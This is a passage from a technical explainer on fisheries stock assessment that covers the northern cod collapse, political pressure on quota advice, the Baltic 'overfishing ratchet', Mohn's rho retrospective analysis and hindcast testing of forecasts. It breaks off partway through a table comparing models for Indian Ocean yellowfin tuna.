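Schijns, Froese and colleagues (*Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*, 2021) modify the growth curve for depleted stocks. Below a quarter of k, they multiply growth by 4B/k to allow for depensation (weaker reproduction at low numbers), of which the Allee threshold mentioned earlier is the extreme case. This reduces growth at a tenth of k from 18% to about 7%. They note that the Canadian government's model for northern cod made no such allowance at the time, though it did show periods of very low productivity.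 Most stocks have spent few years at such low levels, so data to settle whether their growth weakens in this way are scarce. An analyst who fits the growth curve to the good years will forecast a quick recovery.

### Northern cod: two indices and a midpoint

All of these faults can arise without anyone wanting a particular answer. Scientists have argued for three decades about whether wanting one also contributed to the errors with northern cod.

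Catches peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, mostly taken by foreign fleets, and the stock then collapsed. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles. The fisheries department cut the fishing rate to let the stock rebuild, and later aimed for a catch of about 18% of the fishable biomass each year. Its two main indices of stock size were the trawlers' catch rates and an autumn research survey with Canadian data from 1978 onward.

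*Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, a later paper by Baird, Bishop and Murphy, who carried out the assessments, reports that the survey was always the more pessimistic of the two indices. They usually settled on a stock size midway between the two, and had no justification for weighting either index more heavily. To choose a fishing rate for the final year, they looked for the highest correlation, the best fit in recent years or a line passing close to the origin. These criteria nearly always led to different rates, and they sometimes changed criterion from one year to the next.

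The midpoint between a survey estimate of stock size and an estimate from catch rates is correct only if their errors are equal and opposite. If the survey is right and the catch rates imply twice the true stock, the midpoint is 50% too high.

George Winters, who headed another division in the department's Newfoundland office, objected to the method in November 1986. *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* (Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich) quotes the working paper in which he argued that the assessments had overestimated the stock since 1977. He complained that nobody had tested two other possibilities, that both indices might err in the same direction or that one might be so biased that it deserved no weight.

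The department's advisory committee accepted much of this. It calculated that catches at the target rate would have been 30% to 70% lower than those it had advised. But it called the uncertainty "not unusual" for cod in the region and repeated the June estimate of a growing stock. Researchers at Memorial University of Newfoundland reached a similar conclusion from the same data, in a review that an inshore fishermen's association had paid for. A later chair of the committee recalled that the analysis was somewhat naive and that it was "easy for us to discount it".

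### One very good survey

The 1986 autumn survey then found far more cod than the surveys of the previous two years. Baird and colleagues had reasons to distrust the earlier, low results. The bottom water in 1984 and 1985 was the coldest since the survey began, which might have kept cod out of the survey's reach, and some lightly fished flatfish had also declined in the survey. These doubts about the low years made the 1986 increase easier to believe. The 1987 assessment put the biomass of cod aged four and over at about 1.5 million tonnes. By 1990 the team had lowered its estimate for 1986 to about 60% of the earlier one.

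The scientists were right to suspect the 1984 and 1985 surveys, since a later model also showed them to be too low. But the 1986 survey was far too high, and it strongly influenced the assessment. Hutchings and colleagues argue that the scientists should have distrusted it at once, because the stock could not have grown so much in one year.

Uneven scrutiny of this kind is enough to produce a bias. Suppose the true index is 100 and three surveys give 60, 100 and 140, which average to 100. If the analyst finds a plausible, or even good, reason to drop the 60 but doesn't look for a reason to drop the 140, the average becomes 120.

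A government-appointed panel under Leslie Harris examined the failure and found that fishing rates since 1977 had been at least double the target (Harris 1990, *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*). The panel described psychological pressure to accept evidence that fitted one's own hypothesis and to attribute warning signs to temporary environmental disturbances. It also noted a strong emotional commitment to the idea that the rebuilding strategy was working, and it called for rigorous review by scientists from outside the department. But Harris doubted that any other group would have done much better with such short data series.

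### Whether catch rates were to blame

Many people concluded from the collapse that scientists should not trust commercial catch rates. Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that trawler catch rates had led to overestimates in the assessments, and they linked these overestimates to managers' earlier predictions of rapid growth. Murphy and Shelton (1997), in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance*, read this as a veiled accusation that government scientists had distorted their results to fit policy. They reviewed the assessments and found a different source of error in each period.

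| Assessments | Main source of the overestimate, according to Murphy and Shelton |
|---|---|
| 1982–84 | A catch-rate series that joined two different fleets, from before and after 1977 |
| 1987 | The 1986 survey; the catch rates had barely changed |
| 1989–90 | Partly trawlers that kept up high catch rates on dense shoals while the stock fell |
| 1991–92 | Mostly two year classes that looked strong when young and then disappeared |

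They also rejected the claim that catch rates varied roughly with the square root of stock size. In their analysis, catch rates were close to proportional to stock size from 1978 until about 1988, and then stayed too high for the size of the stock. This matters because a modeller can correct for a stable curve but can't foresee a sudden break from the data before it.

Shelton returned to the question in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* (2005), re-estimating the historical stock from survey data alone. The catch rates had contributed to overestimates in some years, but Shelton found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse.

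Murphy and Shelton worked for the department, and Murphy had taken part in the assessments, so they were not neutral judges. Their account of 1987 is still persuasive, because Baird and colleagues also say that the 1986 survey was influential. A rule of trusting surveys over trawlers would not have prevented that error. The table gives explanations only for overestimates, so it can't show whether the scientists caught pessimistic faults sooner than optimistic ones.

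The early critics were also wrong about some things. Winters's alternative index showed the stock falling between 1983 and 1985, but later estimates show it growing towards a peak. Harris thought the scepticism of inshore fishermen should have been a warning, but Murphy and Shelton trace the fishermen's poor catches of the mid-1980s largely to the weak year classes of 1976 and 1977. Winters and the fishermen seem to have been right that the official estimates were too high, but partly for the wrong reasons.

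### The moratorium and the two-year recovery

By 1989 the scientists had corrected much of the error. They calculated that fishing at the target rate would yield 125,000 tonnes that year, and the government set the quota at 235,000. The following year's advice offered three options for 1991: 100,000 tonnes at the target rate, 150,000 as a halfway step and 170,000 at double the target rate. But the scientific committee added that fishing did not need to come down to the target rate in 1991. The committee of industry and government representatives therefore left out the lowest option and debated 150,000, 170,000 and 200,000. The minister chose 190,000.

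On 2 July 1992 the minister closed the fishery, putting 30,000 to 40,000 people out of work. The announcement included a graph projecting that spawning biomass would grow more than sixfold by 1994, to as much as 600,000 tonnes. Hutchings and colleagues show that this required growth of 126% to 200% a year. Published estimates for northern cod, based on data available in 1992, ranged from 9% to 19%. The projection assumed that the starting numbers were exact and that natural mortality was 0.2, a rate at which 67% of the fish survive two years. At the peak rate of 2.5 in the current assessment, fewer than 1% would. Nobody knew about that rate in July 1992, but the data behind the lower growth estimates already existed. The graph's "high" and "low" lines came from two different models and did not show a range of uncertainty.

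Hutchings (2022), in *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries*, relays an account of the graph's origin from Scott Campbell, who headed the department's northern cod research programme. According to Campbell, officials in Ottawa asked the Newfoundland office for model results, and two people familiar with stock models worked on them without any review. Scientists at a later meeting heavily criticised the projections, but they were told it was too late because the minister already had the graph. Hutchings adds that some might defend the two-year figure as necessary to secure income support for the people who had lost their work. So the pressure may have come from a wish to help them.

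### Unwelcome findings after the collapse

The clearest evidence of information control at the department dates from after the moratorium. In 1995, scientists assessing cod in the southern Gulf of St. Lawrence concluded that heavier fishing was the most likely cause of high mortality. A draft public report said seals and environmental conditions were unlikely to be responsible. A senior official in Ottawa asked whether there was evidence for that sentence, and the regional office removed it, although scientists had advised that the evidence supported it.

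The same year, a department scientist told a newspaper that the east coast collapse was "simply overfishing". The department reprimanded the scientist in writing, partly because the remark was inconsistent with the department's official status report. Hutchings and colleagues say the report had left out published research pointing to overfishing.

These episodes can't explain estimates made in the 1980s, but they show that the department asked for more proof of an unwelcome finding than of a welcome one. The minister published a recovery forecast that no one had reviewed. Three years later, the department cut a sentence that had scientific support after one query.

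### Northern cod since the reopening

Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates spawning biomass at 542,000 tonnes (range 423,000 to 696,000) at the start of 2026, and gives a 70% probability that the stock is in its "Healthy Zone".

Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) attributes the new label largely to changed benchmarks, including a lower limit, and denies that there are meaningfully more cod. The department partly agrees, writing that the stock's perceived status has tended to improve more with each assessment than the change in biomass supports. But on the department's figures, spawning biomass rose by 60% between 2024 and 2026, from 1.4 to 2.3 times the same limit. The revised limit and model moved the stock out of the lowest category in 2024, but the improvement since then comes from estimated growth.

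Those estimates depend on a recent decision about which data to use. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) reported that the model was underestimating spawning biomass, a pessimistic error. In 2026 the scientists left out the tagging data from 2020 onwards, because tag returns had not risen when catches did, and this made the estimates more stable. They call this an interim measure and say the cause needs investigation. The decision may well be right, but removing one of two conflicting sources usually makes an estimate more stable, whether or not that source was faulty.

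In June 2026 the department set a commercial quota of 59,000 tonnes. According to Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, total removals will be about 55% higher than in 2025. The group had recommended keeping total removals at 42,867 tonnes. The department projects a 36% chance that spawning biomass will be lower in 2029 than in 2026 if removals are kept at that level, and a 44% chance if they are 64,301 tonnes.

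### The western Baltic and the ratchet

In 2025 the fisheries scientist Rainer Froese and five colleagues described a failure in European fisheries management that resembles the Canadian one. Their main example was the western Baltic, where cod and herring have collapsed. ICES repeatedly forecast more fish for the coming year than there turned out to be, including recoveries that never happened. The European Commission often proposed quotas above the advice based on these forecasts, and ministers usually approved them or went higher. Froese and colleagues call this an "overfishing ratchet", because each step moves the catch limit upward. GEOMAR, Froese's research centre in Kiel, summarises the argument in *Why Europe’s Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025).

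An auditor can separate the steps by writing the quota as a product:

quota / sustainable catch = (advice / sustainable catch) × (proposal / advice) × (quota / proposal)

If the advice is 30% too high and the Commission and the ministers each add 10%, the quota is 1.30 × 1.10 × 1.10 = 1.57 times the sustainable catch. Only the first ratio depends on a hidden quantity, the sustainable catch. Anyone can calculate the other two from published documents and check whether the Commission or the ministers raised the figure in a given year. In the Canadian example, the 1991 quota was 1.9 times the lowest option in the advice.

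Zimmermann and colleagues, whose Thünen Institute is among the national institutes that the criticism covers, point out that ministers set quotas for western Baltic cod below the scientific advice from 2020 to 2023. The ratchet therefore did not operate every year, though it could still have operated in most earlier years. GEOMAR also notes that catches often stayed below the quotas, because fishers stopped when the remaining fish cost more to catch than they were worth. In those years the inflated quota did not determine the catch, but it also no longer protected the stock.

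The Thünen scientists argue that the forecast errors are honest because warming, excess nutrients and loss of oxygen are changing the Baltic faster than the models can track. They write that science can only draw on past observations and that "anything else is fortune telling". This is a good defence of the first few errors, but a record of forecasts that keep coming out too high is also a past observation, and forecasters can use it without understanding the Baltic any better. ICES began correcting for such deviations in 2020, but why it did not start earlier remains to be explained.

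Froese says overfishing alone was enough to collapse the stocks. The Thünen scientists reply that fishing pressure has fallen so much over the past ten years that it no longer has a significant effect on western Baltic cod and herring. Both could be right if fishing depleted the stocks and a changed environment is now keeping them low.

### Telling pressure from honest error

If models simply lag behind the environment, their forecasts should be too high while survival is falling and too low while it is rising. Political pressure for larger catches would push forecasts upward in both cases. Northern cod provides weak evidence for the lag explanation. Its natural mortality has declined since 2020 and the 2025 assessment was too pessimistic, but the department attributes the revisions partly to the conflict with the tagging data.

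The two explanations also imply different patterns of error across stocks. A changing sea should cause forecast errors for every species it affects, including those of little commercial value, and the errors should begin when the environment changes. Pressure should produce larger errors where a big fleet depends on the quota. However, larger errors in valuable stocks would not be enough to show that pressure is the cause, because fleets fish those stocks harder and depleted stocks are also difficult to assess for technical reasons.

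Better evidence comes from the choices made inside an assessment. Scientists run a model many times with different data and settings before they settle on one version. An auditor can list each choice and note whether the selected option gave a higher or lower stock estimate than the main alternative. If the choices favored neither direction, about half would raise the estimate, and ten or more out of twelve would raise it only about 2% of the time. That figure holds only if the choices are independent, and a single sound argument may justify several of them. A lopsided count therefore doesn't prove there was pressure, but it is a reason to read the arguments behind the choices.

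It also matters who chose the model run and whether they had already seen the resulting quota. A scientist who picks a run before seeing its quota can't be choosing it to get that quota. If officials or industry representatives saw the quotas before the choice was made, the auditor needs the rejected runs and the minutes. For northern cod in the 1980s, the advisory subcommittees' reports were not public, and the final documents gave a single consensus view.

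Hutchings and colleagues describe another dispute in which dated memos give direct proof of political influence, because they connect a minister's request to a changed number. The dispute was over how much water the aluminium company Alcan had to leave in the Nechako River in British Columbia for salmon. Several department scientists wanted flows of about 124 cubic metres per second or more. In February 1986 the minister asked for a "more reasonable" claim, and the department then asked the court for 62.8. A scientist whom the department wanted as an expert witness wrote that staff had orders to support the minister while adhering to the scientific advice, and that doing both was impossible. The 1987 settlement allowed 26.5. The cod documents they quote from the 1980s contain nothing comparable. Those documents are better evidence that a committee was slow to act on doubts it had already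 accepted.

### Proposals for an independent body

Hutchings and colleagues wanted a publicly funded science organisation outside the fisheries department, with independence similar to that of the courts. Their model was Canada's old Fisheries Research Board, which lost its independent status in 1972. The new body would set out scientific disagreements openly, show the likely results of cautious and optimistic policies side by side, and release its findings to the public and the minister at the same time. The minister would still set the quota. Hutchings and colleagues rated their proposal above other arrangements, such as rival assessments by interested groups, but called the probabilities in that comparison arbitrary.

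Froese and colleagues go further and propose an institution as independent as a central bank, with catch limits that politicians could not exceed. Zimmermann and colleagues call this undemocratic because some of the decisions are not scientific, such as whether to accept a slower recovery so that more fishing businesses survive. This is a serious objection to binding limits, but it has little force against a body that only advises and publishes. Zimmermann and colleagues also argue that ICES is already an independent institution, with outside reviewers and scientists from countries with no fishing interest in the region. GEOMAR points out that ICES working groups consist mostly of scientists from national fisheries institutes.

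Independence would not fix a short survey series or a wrong death rate. In 1986, a scientist inside the department and a university team outside it both concluded that the estimates for northern cod were too high, so detection was not the main problem. Nobody had a duty to answer them in public before the next quota. Canada's process is more open now. The 2026 review included university scientists, the fishing industry, Indigenous organisations, and the conservation groups Oceana and Oceans North, both of which later criticised the outcome publicly.

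### Questions for an auditor

1. Do commercial catch rates and surveys disagree, and is the fleet fishing a smaller area than before?
2. How much does the forecast change if natural deaths or unreported catches have risen in recent years?
3. What growth rate does a forecast recovery require, and has this stock or a similar one ever achieved it?
4. Who chose the final model run, and had they already seen the quota it would produce?
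5. Were the rejected runs mostly more pessimistic than the chosen one?
6. When the scientists set aside low data points, did they examine the high ones as strictly?
7. What would the stock's status be under the previous benchmarks?
8. By how much did each step between the estimate and the quota raise or lower the catch?
9. Who disagreed, and where is the written reply?

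## Refitting the model with recent years removed

When published estimates for a stock are repeatedly revised downward, the cause may be the model or the choices scientists made between assessments. An analyst can separate the two by keeping today's model unchanged, removing the latest year of data and refitting. The refit gives roughly what today's model would have estimated a year ago. Fisheries scientists call this retrospective analysis, and they call each refit a peel. If the estimates for the same past year move in one direction as the analyst adds years of data back, the assessment has a retrospective pattern.

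### From peels to Mohn's rho

The procedure is mechanical, and most assessment software can run it:

1. Fix the model, including the assumed rate of natural death and the weight on each data source.
2. Fit it to all the data. This is the full model.
3. Remove the latest year of catches and surveys and refit.
4. Remove another year and refit, usually until there are five to seven peels.
5. Plot all the curves on one chart.
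6. Compare each peel's terminal estimate with the full model's estimate for that year, and average the relative differences.

The average is Mohn's rho, after R. Mohn, who introduced the measure in 1999:

rho = (1/n) × Σ (terminal estimate of peel − full model's estimate for the same year) / full model's estimate for the same year

Here n is the number of peels. In the invented example below, the full model uses data up to 2025 and biomass is in thousands of tonnes.

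| Last year of data in the peel | Peel's terminal estimate | Full model's estimate for that year | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 156 | 120 | 0.30 |
| 2021 | 126 | 100 | 0.26 |
| 2022 | 118 | 100 | 0.18 |
| 2023 | 108 | 90 | 0.20 |
| 2024 | 92 | 80 | 0.15 |

The differences add up to 1.09, and dividing by five gives a rho of 0.218. On average, the terminal estimates are about 22% higher than the same model's estimates for those years once it has all the data. Averaging logs, as in the worldwide comparison, gives almost the same answer here, 0.217. Some reports leave out the division. *Report of the Retrospective Working Group* (Legault 2009), a study by scientists at a US government laboratory and their colleagues, defines rho as the sum, which would be 1.09 here. Readers therefore need to know which version a report uses.

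The plot matters as much as rho, because positive and negative differences can cancel when averaged. If the relative differences from the oldest peel to the newest are +0.20, +0.20, 0, −0.20 and −0.20, rho is zero even though the two oldest peels gave higher estimates than the full model and the two newest gave lower ones. According to Legault, a disturbance that lasts a year or two makes the differences switch sign like this, while a lasting change produces differences of only one sign. When the stock is rising or falling steeply, the plotted curves lie close together and the gaps between them are easy to misjudge, so it helps to plot the percentage differences as well.

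### Why peels and published assessments can disagree

Published assessments differ from one year to the next because new data arrive, but also because scientists correct old data, change settings and sometimes replace the model. The peels differ only in how many years of data they include. Legault considers the published record more important to managers, because it contains the estimates they acted on, and the peels more useful for finding an inconsistency within the model.

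The 2025 mackerel benchmark changed the model's rate of natural mortality. Peels (refits with recent years removed) of either the old or the new model would all use that model's rate, so they could not reveal a revision caused by the change.

Peels can also make a model look more accurate than it would have been at the time. Scientists chose its structure after seeing the whole data series, including the years the analyst removes, and peels use corrected versions of old survey figures. The scientists who gave the original advice had neither advantage. If the published estimates contain a run of optimistic errors and the peels do not, the analyst should look at what changed between assessments. If both contain one, the current model probably still has the fault that causes these errors.

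### Where a pattern comes from

A pattern appears when something changed over the years but the model treats it as constant. Suppose a survey ship gets a new net that catches twice as many fish from the same stock. The model assumes the net is unchanged, so it estimates a larger stock. As those fish age, later catches and surveys contain fewer of them than the estimate implied, and the model lowers its estimate for the earlier year. By then it has a new terminal year, for which it overestimates the stock in the same way.

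Legault's group deliberately produced retrospective patterns in simulated stocks whose true size they knew. The three main causes were changes in the share of the catch that gets recorded, in natural mortality, and in the survey's catchability (the ratio between its index and the stock). When the simulated records omitted 60% of the catch from 1990 onwards, estimates of spawning biomass fell as more years of data were added, which is the most common direction in real assessments. When the records omitted the same share before 1990 and were complete afterwards, the estimates rose instead. Closing an area to fishing halfway through the series also created a pattern for animals that stay in one place, because the survey covered the whole stock while the fleet fished only part of it.

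Random noise was a much weaker cause. In a simulation based on summer flounder, noise in the catches and surveys rarely produced a pattern and never a strong one, even when the group increased the noise.

This pattern can hide overfishing from managers. Legault describes a manager who sets the 2002 quota from an overestimate of the stock made in 2001. The 2003 assessment overestimates the 2002 stock for the same reason, so the 2002 fishing rate seems to have been on target. Later assessments show that it was too high, but by then the manager is looking at a new terminal year, in which the fishing rate again seems on target.

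### Choosing the peels, the quantity and the limit

ICES working groups typically use five peels. With fewer, one odd year can dominate the average. With many more, the oldest peels have little data, and the average mixes the present fault with conditions that may have ended long ago. Carvalho, Punt and colleagues (2017) used ten peels in *Can diagnostic tests help identify model misspecification in integrated stock assessments?*

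Analysts usually calculate rho for spawning biomass and for fishing mortality, because harvest rules use both. For fishing mortality, a negative rho indicates optimistic bias. If the final year's catch data are not yet available, ICES compares estimates for the year before, because the final estimate of fishing mortality would be very uncertain. Rho for the number of young fish is harder to interpret. Some models have little information about a new year class until it appears in the catches, so large revisions are normal even when the model is sound. If the harvest rule depends on biomass relative to a limit, the analyst should also calculate rho for that ratio, because the mackerel case showed that the ratio can err in the opposite direction from biomass in tonnes.

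In 2009 Legault could report no accepted limit beyond which rho counts as a pattern. The usual limits now come from *Looking in the rear-view mirror* (Whitten, Muradian and colleagues, 2014), a simulation study that fisheries scientists generally cite as Hurtado-Ferro et al. (2015). For medium- and long-lived species, the accepted range for spawning biomass is −0.15 to 0.20. *A closed-loop simulation framework and indicator approach for evaluating impacts of retrospective patterns* (Huynh, Legault and colleagues, 2022) summarises the general rule as a magnitude of no more than 0.20 to 0.30, depending on the species' life history. The worked example's rho of 0.218 would exceed the limit for cod but might be acceptable for a short-lived fish.

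Legault suggests judging the size of a pattern against the assessment's uncertainty. For yellowtail flounder on Georges Bank, off New England, the group calculated the range of plausible fishing rates for 1998 from assessments ending in each year from 1998 to 2003. The ranges did not overlap when the assessments' final years were more than two years apart. A manager who relied on the earlier range would have been wrong by the later model's standard, even if they had picked the most cautious value in it.

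### Five peels are not five witnesses

All five differences in the worked example are positive, but peels, like successive assessments, are not independent. A peel ending in 2021 uses the same data as the peel ending in 2020, plus one more year, so an unusual survey in 2019 affects both. The analyst also compares every peel with the same full model. If the full model's estimates for those years are 10% too low, five correct peels will each look 11% too high.

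Breivik, Aldrin and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting significant retrospective patterns in state space fish stock assessment*, deal with the overlap by estimating how large rho would be if the model were right. They first fit the model only to data from before the retrospective period, here the last five years. They then simulate the stock forward, with random variation in survival, fishing and the number of young fish, and generate artificial catches and surveys for the missing years. Next, they fit the full model and the peels to the artificial data and calculate rho. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the rho values form the acceptance interval. The artificial peels share data in the same way as the real ones, so the interval accounts for the overlap.

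They applied the test to two Norwegian cod stocks. Northeast Arctic cod has catch data since 1946 and four surveys, while the northern stock of coastal cod has catch data since 1994 and two surveys. For spawning biomass, the interval was narrower than the standard limits of −0.15 to 0.20 for Northeast Arctic cod and wider for coastal cod, so those limits would be too lenient for the first stock and too strict for the second. The P values below give the chance of a rho at least as extreme as the one observed if the model is right.

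| Quantity | Northeast Arctic cod | Coastal cod |
|---|---|---|
| Spawning biomass | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Fishing mortality | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Young fish | 0.15 | 0.08 |

None of the six is significant at the usual 5% level. The test also casts doubt on a decision at a 2021 benchmark, where scientists removed one component from the Northeast Arctic cod model because the plot for fishing mortality looked bad. Every recent estimate in it fell as data were added. Breivik and colleagues put the component back and got a P value of 0.1, which they consider only a weak sign of a fault.

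The simulations also measured how often the test detects a real fault. When natural mortality rose to three times its normal level over the five simulated years, rho for spawning biomass was significant in about 88% of cases for Northeast Arctic cod and 97% for coastal cod. Other drastic changes, such as a fall in reported catch to a third of the actual catch, often went undetected. Changes in the amount of noise had no clear effect on the typical rho. Faults that began before the five years are also a problem, because the model has already absorbed part of them when the simulation starts.

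### Wrong by the same proportion every year

Suppose a model always estimates 30% more fish than there are. The true stock falls from 100 to 90 to 80, and the model's estimates are 130, 117 and 104. Removing the last year changes nothing about the first two, because the peel is wrong by the same factor as the full model:

(1.3 × N − 1.3 × N) / (1.3 × N) = 0

Every difference is zero, so rho is zero and the chart shows a single line, but the quota would be 30% too high every year.

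This happens in practice when a fixed assumption is wrong. Legault notes that a natural mortality rate that is wrong but constant scales the results up or down without producing a pattern. The damage may be less than one would expect from the 30%, because scientists often derive the target fishing rate from the same assumption, and the two errors can partly offset each other. However, rho does not show whether they do.

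Rho compares two estimates, and the true stock appears nowhere in the formula. Very different situations can therefore produce the same value, as these invented cases show for a true stock of 100:

| Peel's terminal estimate | Full model's estimate | Relative difference | True error of the terminal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100 | +0.20 | +20% |
| 156 | 130 | +0.20 | +56% |
| 90 | 75 | +0.20 | −10% |
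| 130 | 130 | 0 | +30% |

The relative difference equals the error only in the first row. In the third row, the terminal estimate was too low, and each new year of data moved the estimate further from the true value.

The simulations support the arithmetic. Whitten and colleagues fitted models to artificial stocks and found that rho was unrelated to the sign or size of the true error in terminal biomass. Rho could be nonzero even when the model was correct, though it tended to be smaller. Legault's group did find in a few cases that rho rose steadily with the size of the fault they had introduced. The two findings are compatible because a larger rho probably means a larger fault when the analyst knows the cause, but the relationship disappears across stocks with different and unknown causes.

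Two other studies measured how often the standard limits flag a wrong model. Carvalho and colleagues simulated 100 data sets for Pacific striped marlin. The limits flagged none of the correct models, but only 11% to 15% of the models with a wrong assumption about natural mortality, reproduction at low stock size or which sizes of fish the fleets catch. Two of those three faults made the estimated ratio of final to initial spawning biomass 13% to 17% too low. In *Good practices, trade-offs, and precautions for model diagnostics in integrated stock assessments*, Kapur, Ducharme-Barth and colleagues tested 1,264 fitted models, nearly all with one to four wrong settings. Each wrong setting was far enough off to shift the final depletion estimate by about 10%. Only 5% of the models had a rho outside the limits.

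These detection rates are far below the 88% and 97% that Breivik and colleagues report for rising natural mortality. The likely reason is that the marlin faults and the wrong settings in the larger study were the same in every year, while natural mortality in the cod test rose during the years that the analyst removes. Kapur and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out change over time may have made patterns harder to detect in their study.

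### How to make a pattern disappear

A review panel may reject an assessment with a large rho, which gives the modeller a reason to reduce it. One way is to give less weight to the data that make the estimates change as years are added. In a simplified example, the model takes a weighted average of two estimates of biomass in 2020. The estimate from the ages of fish in the catch stays at 130 however many years the analyst adds, while the estimate from the survey drops from 130 to 100 as later surveys come in.

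| Weight on the survey | First estimate for 2020 | Later estimate for 2020 | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 130 | 115 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 130 | 127 | 0.02 |

Cutting the survey's weight almost removes the pattern, but if the survey is right and the true figure is 100, it also increases the later estimate's error from 15% to 27%. Kell's *Validation of Alternative Stock Assessment Hypotheses*, an assessment of Atlantic mako sharks, points out that modellers can remove retrospective patterns "by ignoring the data", so it scores forecasts against observations instead.

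Changing the weight given to the data can also reduce the pattern. Huynh and colleagues did this in a model of New England pollock by making the surveys count eight or ten times as much as before, although those surveys catch pollock inefficiently. They did so openly, to create alternative versions of the stock for testing management rules. A modeller who needed a low rho could make the same change and present the result as an improvement.

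Changing the data or the assumptions can also remove a retrospective pattern. Legault's group simulated patterns with three different causes (missing catch, higher natural mortality and changed survey catchability). They tried to repair each one in three ways, by adjusting the catch, the mortality or the surveys just enough to reduce rho. All nine repairs removed the pattern, but none brought the estimates closer to the truth. In the real assessment of Georges Bank yellowtail flounder, scientists split the survey series in two and had the model estimate a separate catchability for each part. The pattern shrank greatly, but only because the estimated catchability rose three- to fivefold, and nothing about the surveys could explain such a rise.

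In *Reducing retrospective patterns in stock assessment and impacts on management performance*, Szuwalski and colleagues (2018) simulated stocks in which natural mortality, growth or the sizes of fish caught changed over time, then allowed one of these to vary in the assessment. This generally shrank the retrospective pattern, whether or not they had chosen the process that had actually changed. When they had chosen the wrong one, the advice was sometimes so wrong that the simulated fleets caught far too much or far too little.

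A repair is more believable when evidence other than its effect on rho supports it. Breivik and colleagues describe two such cases from ICES benchmarks. The survey of Northeast Arctic cod had expanded to a larger area, so scientists let the model use a different catchability before and after the expansion, and the pattern in spawning biomass disappeared. For haddock in the same waters, the assessment had been discarding survey records of the oldest fish, which had become more common over the previous decade. Including those records removed the pattern.

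### What a large rho justifies

An analyst who finds a rho well outside its acceptance interval can conclude that the model's fixed assumptions do not fit both the earlier and the later years. Legault's group recommended treating a strong pattern as grounds for rejecting a model as a basis for advice, and Huynh and colleagues say reviewers typically reject such assessments. Kapur and colleagues advise against automatic pass or fail limits for most diagnostics, including this one, and want analysts to weigh the result together with other tests and the biology of the stock.

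The stated uncertainty is then also unreliable. Legault warns that a catch with a 1% chance of exceeding the target, according to the model, may still be overfishing if the model's entire range of stock estimates is above the true stock size.

The finding doesn't establish which way the model is wrong, and to that extent Cadrin's objection to treating revisions as bias holds for peels as well as for published assessments. Huynh and colleagues avoid the common term "retrospective bias" because nobody knows the true stock. Their work on cod in the Gulf of Maine illustrates how little the pattern reveals about its cause. They built three versions of the stock's history, and in each one rho dropped below 0.15:

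- Fleets had caught 2.25 times the reported amount since 2009.
- Natural mortality had climbed from 0.2 to 0.45 between 1989 and 2007.
- Natural mortality had climbed to 0.4 by 2004, and catches since 2009 were 1.25 times the reported amount.

Under the first version, the remedy is to put inspectors on the docks. Under the second, it is to make a new estimate of how many cod the sea can now support, and better catch records would not help with that. All three versions came from the same stock with the same original pattern.

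Rho has some value for predicting the next revision. Strong patterns usually persist, according to Legault, so a manager who sees a rho of 0.218 for biomass has reason to expect that later assessments will lower this year's figure by somewhat less than a fifth. Some agencies reduce their estimates in advance for this reason. But the direction of the revisions has sometimes reversed suddenly, as it did for Georges Bank cod and summer flounder.

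## Testing forecasts against observations held back

Published revisions and peels both compare one model estimate with another, so neither shows which estimate is closer to the truth. A survey value or a catch rate is a better standard because the assessment model did not produce it and later changes to the model do not alter it. If a model fitted to data up to 2020 forecasts a survey index of 12 for 2021 and the observed value is 9, the forecast was a third too high.

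Kell, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of stock assessment methods*, explain why agreement between successive runs is not enough to validate a model. A modeller can improve agreement by pulling each run's final-year estimate towards those for the preceding years. The estimates then change less when new data arrive, but they may all be biased. If the stock is falling, for example, forecasts from such a model will tend to be higher than the next survey values.

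Held-back observations can in principle also reveal a model that is wrong by the same proportion every year, which Mohn's rho misses. A model that estimates a stock of 130 when the true stock is 100 can match past surveys perfectly by estimating a lower catchability (the ratio of the survey index to the stock). But its forecasts will be too high once boats remove fish. Suppose they catch 20, and growth balances natural deaths. The true stock falls to 80, so the index falls by 20%. The model predicts a fall from 130 to 110, or 15%, so its forecast of the index is about 6% too high. If the catch were only 2, the forecast would be 0.5% too high, an error too small to detect in a noisy survey.

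### How the hindcast test works

In a hindcast test, an analyst makes a forecast from data up to a past date and scores it against what observers recorded later. Following Kell and colleagues, the steps are:

1. Choose a series to forecast, such as a survey index or a fleet's catch rate, and a horizon, meaning how many years ahead to forecast.
2. Remove the values of that series after a past cut-off date.
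3. Refit the model to the remaining data.
4. Forecast the missing value by multiplying the biomass within reach of the gear by the estimated catchability.
5. Subtract the recorded value from the forecast and keep the sign. (Kell and colleagues subtract the other way round, but this order makes optimistic errors positive.)
6. Make a naive forecast for the same year by repeating the last value before the cut-off.
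7. Move the cut-off by a year, repeat, and average the errors for each series separately.

The forecast horizon should match the period for which managers need advice. Tuna commissions typically assess a stock every three years, so Kell and colleagues tested forecasts one and three years ahead.

Analysts differ in how much data they remove. Kell and colleagues removed only the catch rates and left later catches and fish lengths in the model. In *A cookbook for using model diagnostics in integrated stock assessments*, Carvalho, Winker and colleagues (2021) remove all the recent observations and project the stock forward using the catches that fleets actually took. This is closer to a real forecast, although a real forecaster wouldn't know the coming catches.

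### Indian Ocean yellowfin tuna

Kell and colleagues applied the test to yellowfin tuna in the Indian Ocean, where fleets were catching more than 400,000 tonnes a year. Most of the data come from the fishery itself. The main evidence on abundance is the catch rate of longliners, vessels that set long lines of baited hooks. The assessment divides the ocean into four regions and the year into quarters, which gives 16 catch-rate series to predict. The researchers compared three models:

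| Model | How it works | Regions it predicted poorly one year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Stock Synthesis, the official base case | Follows ages in four regions; uses catches, catch rates, fish lengths and tag returns | 2 and 4 |
| ASPM-R, a reduced version of the base case | Keeps the ages and regions but does not fit the lengths | 2 |
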